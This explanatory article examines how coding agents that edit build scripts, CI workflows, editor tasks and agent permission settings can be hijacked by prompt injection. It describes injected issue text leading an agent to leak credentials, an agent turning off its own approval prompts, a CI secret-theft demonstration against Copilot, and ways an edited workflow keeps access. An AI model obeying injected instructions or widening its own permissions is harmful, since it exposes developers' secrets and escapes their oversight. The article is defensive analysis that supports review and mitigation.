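# Coding agents' edits to build scripts, CI workflows and tool settings: why they carry outsized risk

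## Files that tell other programs what to run

Most files in a software project hold the program its developers are writing. A few are control files, which tell other programs what to do with that code: which commands build it, which checks run before a change is accepted, which tools may start, and what those tools may access. Control files include Makefiles, package install scripts, editor settings, coding agents' settings, and the workflow files of continuous integration (CI) services, which build and test a project on a remote machine when somebody changes it.

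A coding agent is an AI model that reads a project, edits its files and runs commands through tools. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Developers routinely let agents edit control files because a new feature often needs a new library or build step. This becomes dangerous when text the agent reads misleads it, because one line in a control file can run commands long after the agent has finished. Such a line can also loosen the limits on the agent itself. For example, a flaw disclosed in 2025 let Copilot turn off its own approval prompts by changing a setting.

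### One change, from the request to the CI run

Suppose a developer has a small web application written in JavaScript. She uses the program Git to record the history of the folder containing her code, called a repository, and keeps a copy on the hosting service GitHub. She plans to ask a coding agent to add a button that exports a table as a spreadsheet.

She first opens the folder in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. The editor reads a subfolder called `.vscode`, where the file `tasks.json` defines tasks, commands that the editor can run for her. Usually she would pick a task from a menu, but a task can also start by itself. In an example from master.dev's *Make VS Code Automatically Run Your Project Startup Commands*, these entries start the project's development server whenever the folder opens, perhaps after a request for permission the first time:

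```
"script": "dev",
"runOptions": { "runOn": "folderOpen" }
```

Some settings in the neighbouring file, `settings.json`, name a program for the editor to run, though the file looks less risky. The line `"php.validate.executablePath": "/usr/bin/php"` determines which copy of PHP the editor uses to check code. Developers commit both files with the source, so everyone who clones the repository (downloads a full copy) gets them too, according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*.

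Some projects include a `devcontainer.json` file, which describes a dev container, a packaged environment where the editor can work partly isolated from the rest of the machine. The line `"postCreateCommand": "npm install"` fetches the project's libraries after the container is created. The configuration also determines how isolated the container is, because it controls the container's access to the host and the network, as Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* points out.

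Now she starts the agent, in this case Anthropic's Claude Code. It reads its permission settings from `.claude/settings.json`, where one entry lets it run the project's tests without asking her:

```
"allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
```

Rules in Claude Code's settings file can allow an action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first, and a rule that forbids always overrides one that allows. Teams can also commit this file so that every developer starts from the same rules, according to Claude Code's permissions documentation.

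The agent also looks for MCP servers, programs that give it extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker. (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol.) Each server has an entry in a settings file, often `mcp.json`, and the core of the entry is a command:

```
"command": "node",
"args": ["tools/server.js"]
```

The agent runs that command to launch the server, as described in *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), a paper on attacks through configuration files.

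With all this in place the agent writes the code for the button. It adds a spreadsheet library to `package.json`, the file in which a JavaScript project lists the packages it depends on, and runs `npm install`, which makes the package manager npm download the library. The same `package.json` has a section for scripts, with entries such as:

```
"prepare": "npm run build"
```

`prepare` is a lifecycle script, a command that npm runs automatically at set points. According to npm's *scripts*, it runs after a plain `npm install` in the project folder and before npm packs the project for others to use.

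Downloaded packages can also contain lifecycle scripts, which npm used to run without requiring approval. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The approvals are stored in the `allowScripts` field of the project's own `package.json`, so the safeguard is itself an entry in a control file. It applies only to dependencies, not to scripts that the project defines for itself.

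To try the button out, the developer types `make test`. Make is an old and still common build tool, and its control file, the Makefile, consists of rules like this one:

```
test:
	npm test
```

The word before the colon is the target, and the indented line is the recipe, the command that Make runs. Many targets are files to build, but a target can also be the name of an action, as GNU's *What a Rule Looks Like* explains. This recipe calls npm, which looks up `test` in `package.json` and finds an entry such as `"test": "jest"`, which runs the testing tool Jest. The permission rule quoted earlier approved the command `npm test`, but `package.json` determines what that command runs.

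The tests pass and she commits the change, which means recording it in the project's history. Git first checks for hooks, scripts that it runs by itself on an event such as a commit. Traditionally a hook is a script in the folder `.git/hooks`. Since April 2026 a developer can define one in Git's configuration files instead, in the form that GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) shows:

```
event = pre-commit
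command = ~/bin/linter --cpp20
```

A pre-commit hook can run a linter, which checks code for style and common errors. If the hook reports failure, Git abandons the commit. Unlike the other families, hooks do not normally arrive with a project. A new clone gets only disabled samples, according to a note in the source history of Git's *clone*, so a working hook is usually there because a person or program on that machine, such as a coding agent, installed it.

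Finally she sends the change to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main version. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, reads the workflow files in `.github/workflows`. The essentials of a CI workflow are an event and a command:

```
on: pull_request
      - run: npm test
```

Jobs and steps come between the two. They group the commands and put them in order. The commands run on a machine called a runner, which may also hold secrets, such as the passwords, keys or tokens a project needs to publish a release.

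Agents occasionally change these files in ordinary work. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub up to October 2025. About one in fourteen (2,383) changed CI files, and nearly all of those changes concerned GitHub Actions. (The 3.25% in the paper's abstract is the share of files in YAML, the format that CI services use, but most YAML files have nothing to do with CI.) Developers merged 68% of the pull requests that touched CI files and 72% of the others, so any extra scrutiny of agents' CI changes had little visible effect on how many were accepted.

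Other languages have counterparts, such as `pyproject.toml` for Python and `pom.xml` or `build.gradle` for Java. Liu and colleagues searched official documentation and technical blogs for files that can contain commands and that people commonly ask agents to edit, and identified eleven. One of them, `~/.bashrc`, is outside any project and holds commands that a terminal runs when it starts.

### How a coding agent writes files, and when it asks

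The model inside an agent produces only text. To change a file, it writes a request to use a tool, giving the file's name and new content, and the program around the model carries out the request. The result goes back to the model, which then chooses its next step. In the cycle Liu and colleagues describe, the agent interprets the user's request, looks up guidance online if needed, edits files or runs commands, and reads the results. The agent can change a file with an editing tool or with a shell command such as `sed`, which can rewrite text in place.

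Approval prompts appear after the model requests an action and before the action runs. How many a developer sees depends on the permission mode. Claude Code's *Permission modes* describes several. In Manual mode, the program prompts the developer before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Another mode lets the agent create and edit project files freely, for developers who would rather review the result afterwards. In auto mode, where interactive sessions now normally start, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. Settings that let an agent act without asking its user first are generally called auto-approval. Claude Code never auto-approves writes to certain protected paths unless the user started the session in a way that permits bypassing the checks.

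When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, the developer can allow it once or choose not to be asked again. The second choice saves a rule to a control file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. The program around the model enforces such rules regardless of what the model has read, so they are much more reliable than an instruction to the model. This also makes it important who can write to the file.

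VS Code's agents can save edits directly to the project folder, and VS Code advises developers to inspect the changes before committing them. That is sensible for ordinary code, but it may be too late for files that tell other programs what to run. The developer has probably built and tested the project by then, and restoring the old file does not undo a command that has already run.

### Prompt injection

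The model receives everything as text, including the developer's request, the project's files, the output of commands and the web pages it has looked up. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. In Visual Studio Code's example, a retrieved document contains an instruction to disregard the user's request and follow some other workflow.

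An attacker can give an agent malicious instructions without access to the developer's machine. The instructions can be in a README file (the introduction to a project), a forum post or a blog article. They can also be hidden in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but an agent may still read. Visual Studio Code warns that any file an agent reads could, in theory, contain such an injection.

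Liu and colleagues describe a case from the security company Invariant Labs. An attacker posts an issue (normally a bug report or request) in a public repository. The repository's developer later asks her agent to deal with the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's text, searches her private repositories for credentials, and copies what it finds into the public one. An agent that carries out an attacker's instructions with its user's permissions is called a hijacked agent.

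That case involves no control file, and the theft happens in front of the user, who could notice the agent opening files unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues see this as the weakness of such attacks. An edit to a control file is harder to spot, particularly when the user has asked for one. If the installation guide for the spreadsheet library had called for an extra entry in a settings file, the agent might have added it along with the button, and the developer would have had little reason to find that odd.

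### Three ways a control file turns harmful

This section covers hijacked agents that edit control files. In these cases, the project was sound to begin with, the developer had good reason to trust it, and her own agent added the harmful line. Two other situations look similar but need different defences.

An attacker can supply a project whose control files are malicious from the start. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) covers a campaign that Jamf Threat Labs described in January 2026. The attackers handed out repositories, often as part of a supposed job application, and once the victim told VS Code to trust the folder, commands in `tasks.json` could run. The attack didn't require a coding agent. The defence is to withhold trust, which keeps the folder in Restricted Mode, where VS Code disables or limits tasks, debugging,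 many settings and its agents. Daniel Imms, a VS Code developer, argued that users who click past the warning are defeating the protection. He doubted that the editor would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, but VS Code now opens new folders that way by default.

That helps much less against a hijacked agent, because agents run only in folders that the developer has already trusted. The trust applies to the folder even if its files later change, and it covers, for example, MCP entries in the project's own settings. A hijacked agent writes the harmful line after the folder is trusted, whereas in a malicious repository the attacker has already written it. The two situations can overlap, since a stranger's project may have clean control files and an injection in its documentation. Imms noted that a malicious repository could now be as innocuous as a prompt injection hidden in a text file.

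In the remaining situation, the agent makes an honest mistake by misunderstanding the request or doing poor work. No attacker is involved, so nobody is trying to make the change look normal. In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) ran an automatic quality checker over 945 build files from 387 pull requests by coding agents, before and after the agents' changes. New problems appeared in 66 files, while 31 improved. Most were maintenance problems, the most common being a dependency with no fixed version, but five were passwords or other credentials written directly into the file. Developers merged 61% of the pull requests, mostly without changes. The checker looks for known bad habits, so these figures measure sloppiness better than danger, but they do suggest that agents' edits to build files tend to meet little resistance.

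## Why a small edit to these files can do so much

An attacker who has hijacked an agent can make it run a harmful command immediately or write the command into a control file for another program to run. Running it immediately is simpler, but the agent has to request the command, so the developer may see it, and the command runs only once, on one machine. An edit to a control file has none of these limits, and it usually doesn't depend on a bug, because Makefiles, editor tasks and CI workflows are meant to run commands later, repeatedly and for everyone on a project.

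### The agent never requests the suspicious command

Approval prompts work best on commands. A developer will probably refuse if her agent asks to send a file of passwords to an unknown address. If it asks to change a Makefile, she sees a few new lines in a file she may have told it to change. If edits to project files are auto-approved, she sees no prompt at all. Make runs the new line when somebody next types `make test`, perhaps days after the agent's session ended.

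Liu and colleagues treat this delay as the main difference between their Cuckoo Attack and earlier attacks on agents. Some agents show a summary of their plan first, but that helps little when the user has asked for the edit, because "install the package and edit `mcp.json`" is an accurate summary whether or not the edit includes an extra command.

The delay can also be just seconds, as when an agent edits the `test` script in `package.json` and then runs `npm test`, which was already approved.

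Some control files start a program without containing anything that looks like a command. If a package's main folder has a file called `binding.gyp` and the package defines no install script of its own, npm compiles the package during installation, according to npm's documentation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) reports that a package fetched from a Git repository could include its own npm settings file, `.npmrc`, with a line that made npm run another program instead of Git, even if the developer had told npm to ignore scripts. Version 12 prevents this by refusing packages from Git repositories unless the developer allows them.

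### The line runs with the rights of whoever builds

A command in a Makefile normally has the same access as the person who runs Make, no matter who wrote it. If a developer can read her cloud credentials and the SSH keys that log her in to servers, the command can read them too. On a CI service, the command has the runner's access. The blogger Stéphane Robert makes the same point about npm's install scripts and adds that often nobody knows they are there. These scripts can have more access than the developer. *Make install scripts opt-in*, a proposal for the change that npm made in version 12, notes that many environments run them as root, the administrator account, because of a common troubleshooting fix.

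This matters most when the agent has fewer rights than the developer. An agent may work in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what it can read, write or reach, but it still needs to write to the project folder to be useful. If the developer then builds the project outside the sandbox, the agent's line runs without those limits. Some products confine only the agent's editing tools to the project folder, but Liu and colleagues point out that files such as `mcp.json` and `devcontainer.json` are usually inside that folder.

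The same file can be fairly harmless in one place and dangerous in another. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. A skill runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API. In Claude Code, it can run with all the user's permissions on their own machine, although Claude Code now has optional isolation modes.

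### One line, 140 runs a day

Suppose 20 developers on a team each build a project five times a day, and their CI service builds it another 40 times a day. Every build uses the same Makefile recipe. If an agent adds a one-line command to the recipe and the team merges the change, the command runs 20 × 5 + 40 = 140 times a day, whereas it would have run only once if the agent had run it directly.

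Forty CI runs a day is not a lot for a team of that size. Ghaleb counted 99,930 completed workflow runs across 31,048 pull requests by agents, about 3.2 each, so a dozen pull requests a day would produce roughly forty runs. The line would have run 1,400 times if the team took two working weeks to notice it.

The example assumes that everyone has already downloaded the change. Until the team merges it, the line runs only where somebody builds that version, usually on the developer's own machine and in the CI runs for her pull request. After the merge, ordinary updates carry it into folders that colleagues' editors already trust. Liu and colleagues compare the effect to a worm, since anyone who clones the repository and uses the infected file becomes the next victim. The comparison is a little strong for a single project, because people have to commit, merge and download the change, but they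 do so routinely.

The number of runs also overstates the harm from theft, because a second run on the same machine steals little that the first one missed. A more useful count is the 21 accounts affected, which belong to 20 developers and one CI service. But a line that runs only once a month can be worse than any of these if it is in the recipe for publishing a release, where it may have access to the publishing credentials.

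Repetition matters more for persistence, the attacker's continued access after the original session has ended. In a case Liu and colleagues describe, the line in the control file only downloads and starts a harmful program. Antivirus software may find and delete the program, but the line remains, and the next build downloads the program again. Many CI services give every run a fresh machine, which removes anything an earlier run installed but still receives the line with the rest of the repository.

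### Few people read the change

Liu and colleagues think developers don't read changes to control files closely, which would make all this matter more. In what they call the "configure and forget" pattern, developers rarely look at a configuration file again once it works, unless something breaks.

*Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) examined 502,931 reviewed changes from Qt and Eclipse, two large open-source communities. Reviewers commented on 5.87% of changes that touched only build files, compared with 12.52% of changes to tests alone and 16.61% of changes to the program itself. The gap remained when one change included both kinds of file, with build files drawing comments 7.18% of the time and program files 14.18%, so build changes being easier may not be the whole explanation.

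When reviewers did comment on build files, they pointed out defects more often than earlier studies had found for other code. So there probably were problems to find, though reviewers may comment on build files only when something is clearly wrong. Nejati and colleagues also interviewed nine developers, and eight said their colleagues lacked interest in build tools or knowledge of them. A small group of specialists ends up doing most of the reviewing.

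These data end in March 2022, before coding agents were common. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied only agents' pull requests from June and July 2025 that developers had merged and that changed both application code and infrastructure files, mostly CI files. In one dataset, 43.1% were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, and in the other, 56.2% were. Half of these merges took about 30 minutes or less. Among comparable changes by human developers, 19% were merged without a comment or review from anyone else.

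The evidence is mixed on whether CI files in particular get less review. In the larger dataset, with 687 matched pairs, agents' pull requests got more review when they included infrastructure files (53.1%, against 47.5% for code alone). In the smaller one, with 80 pairs, they got less (36.2% against 52.5%). The developer who started the agent may have checked a change that was merged silently, but the figures show that agents' changes often don't get a review from a second person.

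Developers may be relying on automated checks. Ghammam and Almukhtar found that developers usually merged agents' build changes as soon as the checks had passed, often with no more comment than "LGTM" (looks good to me). But a passing check is weak evidence that a change is harmless, because an attacker has every reason to leave the build working. It is even weaker evidence if the pull request also edits the workflow that defines the checks. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure.

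Harmful lines can also look normal. Setting up a dev container usually involves downloading packages and scripts from several places, so one more download hardly stands out. A new package is even easier to miss in a lock file, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. According to *Make install scripts opt-in*, GitHub hides large changes to lock files by default, and few reviewers read them carefully.

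### Settings change the rules for later actions

Agent settings are different because a small edit can do a lot without running anything. For example, a new rule in `.claude/settings.json` can let the agent use a group of commands without asking, both in this session and in later ones. The developer has no harmful command to notice, only a missing prompt. Copilot's 2025 flaw was of this kind.

A wrong setting can be very expensive even without an attacker. Nejati and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in less than an hour after an incorrect setting reactivated old code.

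npm's `allowScripts` field is a useful example, because small differences in an entry matter so much. npm's approval command normally records the exact version of the package that the developer has reviewed. An entry that gives only the package's name also covers every future version, including code that nobody has written yet. The design in *Make install scripts opt-in* ignores any `allowScripts` field in a downloaded package, so a package can't approve itself. An agent that can edit the project's own `package.json` can approve it, though.

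Agent skills have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers ran ransomware through a skill. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. If an agent later edited the files of an approved skill, the new instructions would presumably have the same permissions, unless the product checked for changes.

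### How the families compare

Not every control file has all of these properties. A harmful Git hook, for instance, usually affects only one machine.

| Family | What triggers it | Whose rights it uses | Does it travel with the repository? | Does the user see it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build files, such as a Makefile | Somebody builds or tests the project | The developer's or the runner's | Yes | In the terminal, among a lot of other output |
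| Scripts in `package.json` | Commands such as `npm install` and `npm test` | The developer's or the runner's | Yes | Partly, in the terminal |
| CI workflows | An event such as a pull request | The runner's, with any secrets it receives | Yes | Only in the CI service's log |
| Editor tasks and settings | Opening the folder, choosing a task or using a feature | The developer's | Yes, if they are in the project folder | Tasks usually appear in a terminal, but programs named in settings often run in the background |
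| Dev container files | Creating or starting the container | The container's, which the same file can widen | Yes | In the setup log |
| Git hooks | A commit or another Git event | The developer's | Normally no | Only what the hook prints |
| MCP entries | The agent starts the server | The developer's | Yes, if they are in the project's settings | Usually not |
| Agent permission settings | The agent starts or requests an action | The agent's, which the file can widen | Shared settings do, personal ones don't | No, though a prompt may be missing |

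When one of these files runs in a terminal, a developer could see what it does, but that doesn't help much. A large build can print thousands of lines, and hardly anyone watches for one unfamiliar download.

### The objection that all code executes

A sceptic could say that none of this is special to control files, because developers run application code and tests with the same rights, on the same machines and just as often. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* makes this argument about packages. It says that a package's code can still run when its install script is blocked, because the project will eventually import the package.

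The objection is right for code that the test suite runs. Suppose the hijacked agent had put its harmful line in a test file instead of the Makefile. The testing tool would later run it with the developer's rights on every machine that ran the tests. If every build in the invented example ran the test suite, the count would still be 140 a day. Reviewers might be more likely to notice the line, but only somewhat, judging by the comment rates for tests and build files. A team gains little by guarding its Makefile closely if it lets an agent write tests that run outside any sandbox. Application code can even be the better target, since it may run on servers that hold customers' data.

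*Make install scripts opt-in* responds to a common objection to restricting install scripts, that "you're going to run the code anyway". Application code runs only if something imports it, whereas an install script needs only to be in a package somewhere in the project's chain of dependencies. It can therefore run on a build machine that assembles the application without starting it. It also runs immediately, so a developer who mistypes a package's name and installs a malicious lookalike has no time to notice the mistake. Ordinary code in that package would do nothing until she used it.

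npm's new block on these scripts spares the project's own, which are, as the proposal puts it, "under the developer's direct control". That is a reasonable assumption about a person who writes her own `package.json`. It is much weaker when a hijacked agent has been editing the file.

A careful developer can read ordinary code before running it, but some of these files can start a task as soon as she opens the folder. If she downloads a proposed change and opens it in her editor to review it, a harmful task may run before she has read it, provided that she has trusted the folder and allowed automatic tasks.

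It also fails for settings that remove approval. A malicious function in the spreadsheet button can do whatever its access allows each time it runs, but its presence in the code doesn't change which actions the agent needs approval for. A permission rule does, even for actions unrelated to the button. CI workflows are similar because they determine which events start a run and which secrets its commands receive.

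Code that an agent writes and that runs with the developer's full rights could change the agent's settings file. Blocking the agent's own edits to that file therefore protects it fully only if the agent's code can't change it either.

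## How an edited CI workflow gives lasting access

A harmful line in a CI workflow can keep working long after the agent that wrote it has stopped, even after the team replaces the passwords the line stole. It can also run before anyone has approved it. Whether it does depends on which copy of the workflow file the CI service uses and what the service gives each run. The rules below are for GitHub Actions as of late 2026.

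### What a run can reach

Each job in a workflow runs on a machine called a runner. The job's commands can read the files on that machine and use its network connection and any credentials GitHub gives the job.

GitHub automatically creates a credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN` for every job. It is a temporary key to the repository that contains the workflow. According to GitHub, it expires when the job finishes, or after at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 hours on the project's own machines. Originally, this token could read and write almost everything in the repository. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) recounts that GitHub made it read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organizations and repositories. Older projects may therefore still have the broad version. A workflow can also request more access than the default with a `permissions:`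 line.

The other credentials are secrets that the team has stored with GitHub for a repository, an organization or an environment such as production. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes it. This helps prevent accidental exposure but does little against somebody who can edit the file and add the secret's name. Microsoft's *Manage secrets in GitHub* notes that anyone who can edit a workflow file can use and read the secrets in it. A workflow can use up to 100 repository secrets and 100 organization secrets, in addition to those of an environment.

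An edit can expose all this without containing a suspicious command. Workflows often use actions, which are ready-made steps that other people publish, and an edit can add one in a single line. GitHub's *Secure use* warns that a single compromised action could reach every secret configured on the repository and might be able to use the job's token to write to the repository.

Getting a secret out of the runner is rarely difficult. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* lists three ways: printing it to the log, sending it to an outside address, and embedding it in files that the run saves. GitHub masks secrets in logs, but Houwing points out that code can still read them and print them in another form.

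### Which version of the file runs

A repository can contain several versions of the same workflow, because each branch (a parallel version of the project) has its own copy. The default branch, usually called `main`, is where the team merges finished work. A fork is a copy of the whole repository under somebody else's account, which strangers usually use to propose changes.

The table follows GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* and GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, and describes public repositories.

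| Event | Copy of the workflow that runs | What the run can receive | When an agent's edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | The commit just pushed, on any branch | Secrets and the usual job token | At the push, before any merge |
| `pull_request`, from a branch of the same repository | A trial merge of the proposal | Secrets and the usual job token | When the pull request opens or changes, before any merge |
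| `pull_request`, from a fork | A trial merge of the proposal | No secrets and a read-only token | Before any merge, but with little to steal |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch's | Secrets and a token that can write | Only after merging |
| `schedule` | The default branch's | Secrets and the usual job token | Only after merging |
| `workflow_run` (another workflow starts or finishes) | The default branch's | Secrets and a token that can write | Only after merging |

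The first two rows matter most for coding agents. If a hijacked agent edits a workflow on a new branch and pushes it, the edited version can run immediately with the repository's secrets. The workflow may be restricted to pushes to `main`, but that condition is in the same file, so the agent can remove it. Reviewing the change before merging protects `main`, but the workflow may already have exposed the secrets by then.

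GitHub is much stricter with pull requests from forks, because someone without write access controls their contents. It withholds secrets, makes the token read-only and may hold a newcomer's run until a maintainer approves it. A hijacked agent usually avoids these limits because it works with the permissions of a developer who can push to the repository itself, so GitHub treats its branch as trusted.

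For `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch instead of the pull request. GitHub introduced this event in 2020 for tasks that need a token with write access, such as labelling pull requests from forks. It is safe as long as the run uses only files from the default branch, but it becomes dangerous when the workflow fetches and runs the contributor's code. In GitHub's example, the workflow runs `make test` with the Makefile from the pull request, so a stranger can put a command in the Makefile and have it run with the project's secrets. The rule therefore protects the workflow file but not the other control files that the workflow uses.

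An agent could create this opening with a small edit that somebody merges. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026) write that "the unsafe version is one line away from the safe one" and link several attacks on Python packages to such triggers.

GitHub has tightened the `pull_request_target` event three times in about a year. Since 8 December 2025, the event has always taken the workflow from the default branch instead of the branch the pull request targets (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). In June 2026, the standard step for fetching code began to refuse the common unsafe cases unless the workflow contains the setting `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, which GitHub (2026) named so that reviewers would spot it easily. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026)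 announced that public repositories would block the event unless a policy allows it, while private repositories would keep it.

These changes mostly protect projects from strangers. They have no effect on a `push` workflow that a developer's own agent has edited.

### What happened with Copilot's branches

In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan separates privileged from unprivileged runs. On a public repository, a privileged run comes from the default branch or a feature branch and can use secrets and a token with write access. An unprivileged run comes from a fork and gets neither. Access depends on where the code is, so an agent's code on one of the repository's own branches can run with these privileges without anyone having read it.

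GitHub released its Copilot agent as a public preview in May 2025. A user assigns it an issue, and it writes the code, pushes it to a feature branch and opens a pull request. Because that branch is in the repository itself and not in a fork, the agent's workflows were privileged. GitHub places the same restrictions on pull requests from Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, as on those from forks. For Copilot, it instead required somebody with write access to the repository to approve any run the agent triggered.

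Khan found that this did not cover runs that other people triggered. In his demonstration, the attacker posts a reasonable feature request, which a maintainer reads and assigns to Copilot. In the seconds before Copilot reads the issue, the attacker edits it to also request a new workflow that uses `pull_request_target`. Copilot commits the workflow to its feature branch. The attacker then opens a pull request from a fork, aimed at that branch. Under the rules at the time, GitHub ran the branch's version of the workflow with the repository's secrets, although nobody had merged or approved it. Meanwhile, the attacker could restore the original issue and delete the record of the edit.

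This was a researcher's test, and GitHub blocked the trigger within two days of his report. GitHub fixed the flaw that allowed the last-second edit in July, and its default-branch rule of December 2025 blocked this kind of attack more generally. Khan had also reported a second problem, which he did not describe but said was still present on 2 December 2025.

His remaining worry is that a developer who approves Copilot's runs many times a day may tire of it and write a script that approves them, perhaps after a quick check by another model. A person would then review only the initial request to the agent.

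An agent on a developer's own machine may not have even that approval step. If it pushes with her account, GitHub has no obvious way to tell its pushes from hers. Khan complained that GitHub held Copilot's workflow runs for approval but didn't offer the same hold for other companies' agents. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes policies that can now give an account write access without letting it start workflows. That should help with agents that have their own accounts.

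### Why the access lasts

Suppose a team merges an agent's edit to a scheduled workflow, and the edit includes a line that copies a publishing key to an attacker. GitHub lets scheduled workflows run as often as every five minutes, so the line could run up to 288 times a day, though GitHub may delay or drop some runs when it is busy.

An edited workflow keeps running after the agent's session ends, because GitHub starts the runs. The job token's short life limits a thief who has copied one token, but it doesn't help much against an edited workflow, which gets a new token with every run.

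Now suppose the team learns of the leak and replaces the key at noon but doesn't notice the line. GitHub reads repository and organization secrets when it queues a run, and environment secrets when the job that uses them starts. The run at 12:05 receives the new key and sends it to the attacker. If the key is an organization secret, every workflow that uses it receives the replacement. A team should remove the line and stop any runs in progress before replacing the secrets.

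Removing the line from `main` may not be enough. Any branch created while the line was there has its own copy, and a later push to that branch can run it if the workflow responds to pushes. GitHub's 2025 announcement describes the same problem with `pull_request_target`, where attackers exploited outdated workflows on other branches after maintainers had fixed the default branch and assumed the flaw was gone. The change GitHub announced solved the problem only for that event.

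An attacker can delete the issue or web page that misled the agent as soon as the agent has acted on it, and the edited workflow will keep running. An investigator may then find a harmful line committed under the developer's name and no sign of where it came from. If the misleading text is still there, the team has to deal with it as well as the workflow, or the next agent that reads it may put the line back.

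GitHub associates each scheduled workflow with a user. The schedule keeps running after that user leaves or is removed from the organization, as long as their account is still active.

The access is durable but not especially well hidden. The whole team can read the file that contains the line, and the CI service lists each run. GitHub also makes it harder for a workflow to spread. If a workflow pushes code with its job token, the push doesn't start another workflow, and if it opens a pull request, the resulting runs need approval. In a public repository, GitHub disables scheduled workflows after 60 days without activity, but an active project won't reach that limit. The access probably lasts mostly because nobody rereads the file, since build and CI files tend to get little attention.

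Stolen credentials can also keep working after the line is removed. The job token soon expires, but a stored key works until somebody revokes it, and some keys give access to much more than the project. GitHub's *Compromised runners* says workflows should never use a personal account's SSH keys, because such a key gives read and write access to all of that person's repositories and to those they can access through an organization.

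### Runners that the project owns

GitHub's own runners use a fresh machine for each job, but some projects run jobs on machines they operate themselves, called self-hosted runners, perhaps because they need special hardware or access to an internal system. Self-hosted runners may keep files from one job to the next.

On a runner that persists between jobs, a harmful line needs to run only once. It could leave behind a program that remains after the team reverts the workflow, so the team would also have to rebuild the machine. GitHub's *Secure use* describes how one job can interfere with others, for example by reading variables that a later job uses or writing to a folder whose files a later job processes. If several repositories share the runner, an edit in the least important one might expose the others.

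What an attacker can reach through an edited workflow also depends on the runner's network. A GitHub-hosted runner is normally outside a company's network, but a self-hosted one may be able to reach internal databases and servers that outsiders can't. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023) quotes GitHub's advice to use self-hosted runners only with private repositories, because anybody can fork a public one and open a pull request that runs code on the machine. That doesn't protect against a hijacked agent, which can push to a private repository if its user can. For workflows that use `pull_request_target`, GitHub tells projects to restrict the runner's access to internal resources and never reuse the runner across runs. Both precautions would make sense for any workflow that agents can edit.

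GitHub's own machines don't fully prevent lasting access, because some data passes between runs on purpose. Many workflows keep a cache, a store of downloaded or built files that makes later runs faster. According to Houwing, Khan showed in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could still plant files in the cache that a release workflow might later use. GitHub now stops `pull_request_target` runs from writing to the default branch's cache unless the workflow opts out.

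### Reviewing a two-line change

Suppose that the team from the earlier example has a workflow that runs `npm test` for every pull request. A developer asks her agent to send the results to a reporting service. The agent pushes a branch to the team's repository and opens a pull request that adds two lines below the test command:

```
       - run: npm test
+        env:
+          REPORT_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REPORT_TOKEN }}
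```

This is an ordinary way to pass a secret to a step, much like the example in GitHub's *Use secrets*. A reviewer should ask four questions about it, and will need to look beyond these two lines to answer most of them.

The `on: pull_request` line at the top of the file makes GitHub run the workflow when someone opens or updates a pull request. The branch is in the team's own repository, so GitHub has probably already run the new version and given the secret token to the tests. If the reviewer finds something wrong, the team should replace the token as well as reject the change.

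The change has no `permissions:` line, so the job token has the same permissions as before, though the reviewer should check whether the repository still has the old, broad default. The new permissions come from `REPORT_TOKEN`. If it can only upload reports, a thief could do little more than send false ones, but the two lines are much more dangerous than they look if somebody has reused an administrator's key.

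**Which secrets can it read?** There is only one secret, but everything that `npm test` starts can read it, including the test files and any package they load, which is far more code than the reporting tool. The reviewer should also look for expressions that request all of a repository's secrets at once, as the workflow in Khan's demonstration did.

On a GitHub-hosted runner with the usual settings, a command can send data to almost any address on the internet. Nothing in the change restricts the token to the reporting service.

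The reviewer might ask for the upload to be a separate job that runs only after a push to `main`, and for only that job to have access to the token. A separate step in the same job would be weaker, because the tests could alter files that the next step uses. A separate job protects the token from a bad test or package, but somebody could still edit the workflow again on another branch. Guarding against that requires limits outside the file, such as restrictions on which branches may use the token.

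The original two lines could also lead to a worse change. Pull requests from forks receive no secrets, so the upload would fail for outside contributors, and somebody may ask an agent to fix it. Changing `pull_request` to `pull_request_target` makes the secret available, but the run then tests the default branch instead of the contributor's code. The obvious next fix is to check out the contributor's code, which lets a stranger's tests read the secret. GitHub says developers often choose `pull_request_target` so that they can test forks with access to secrets. Each edit would look like a reasonable repair to a reviewer who saw only the changed lines.

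### Agents that already run inside a workflow

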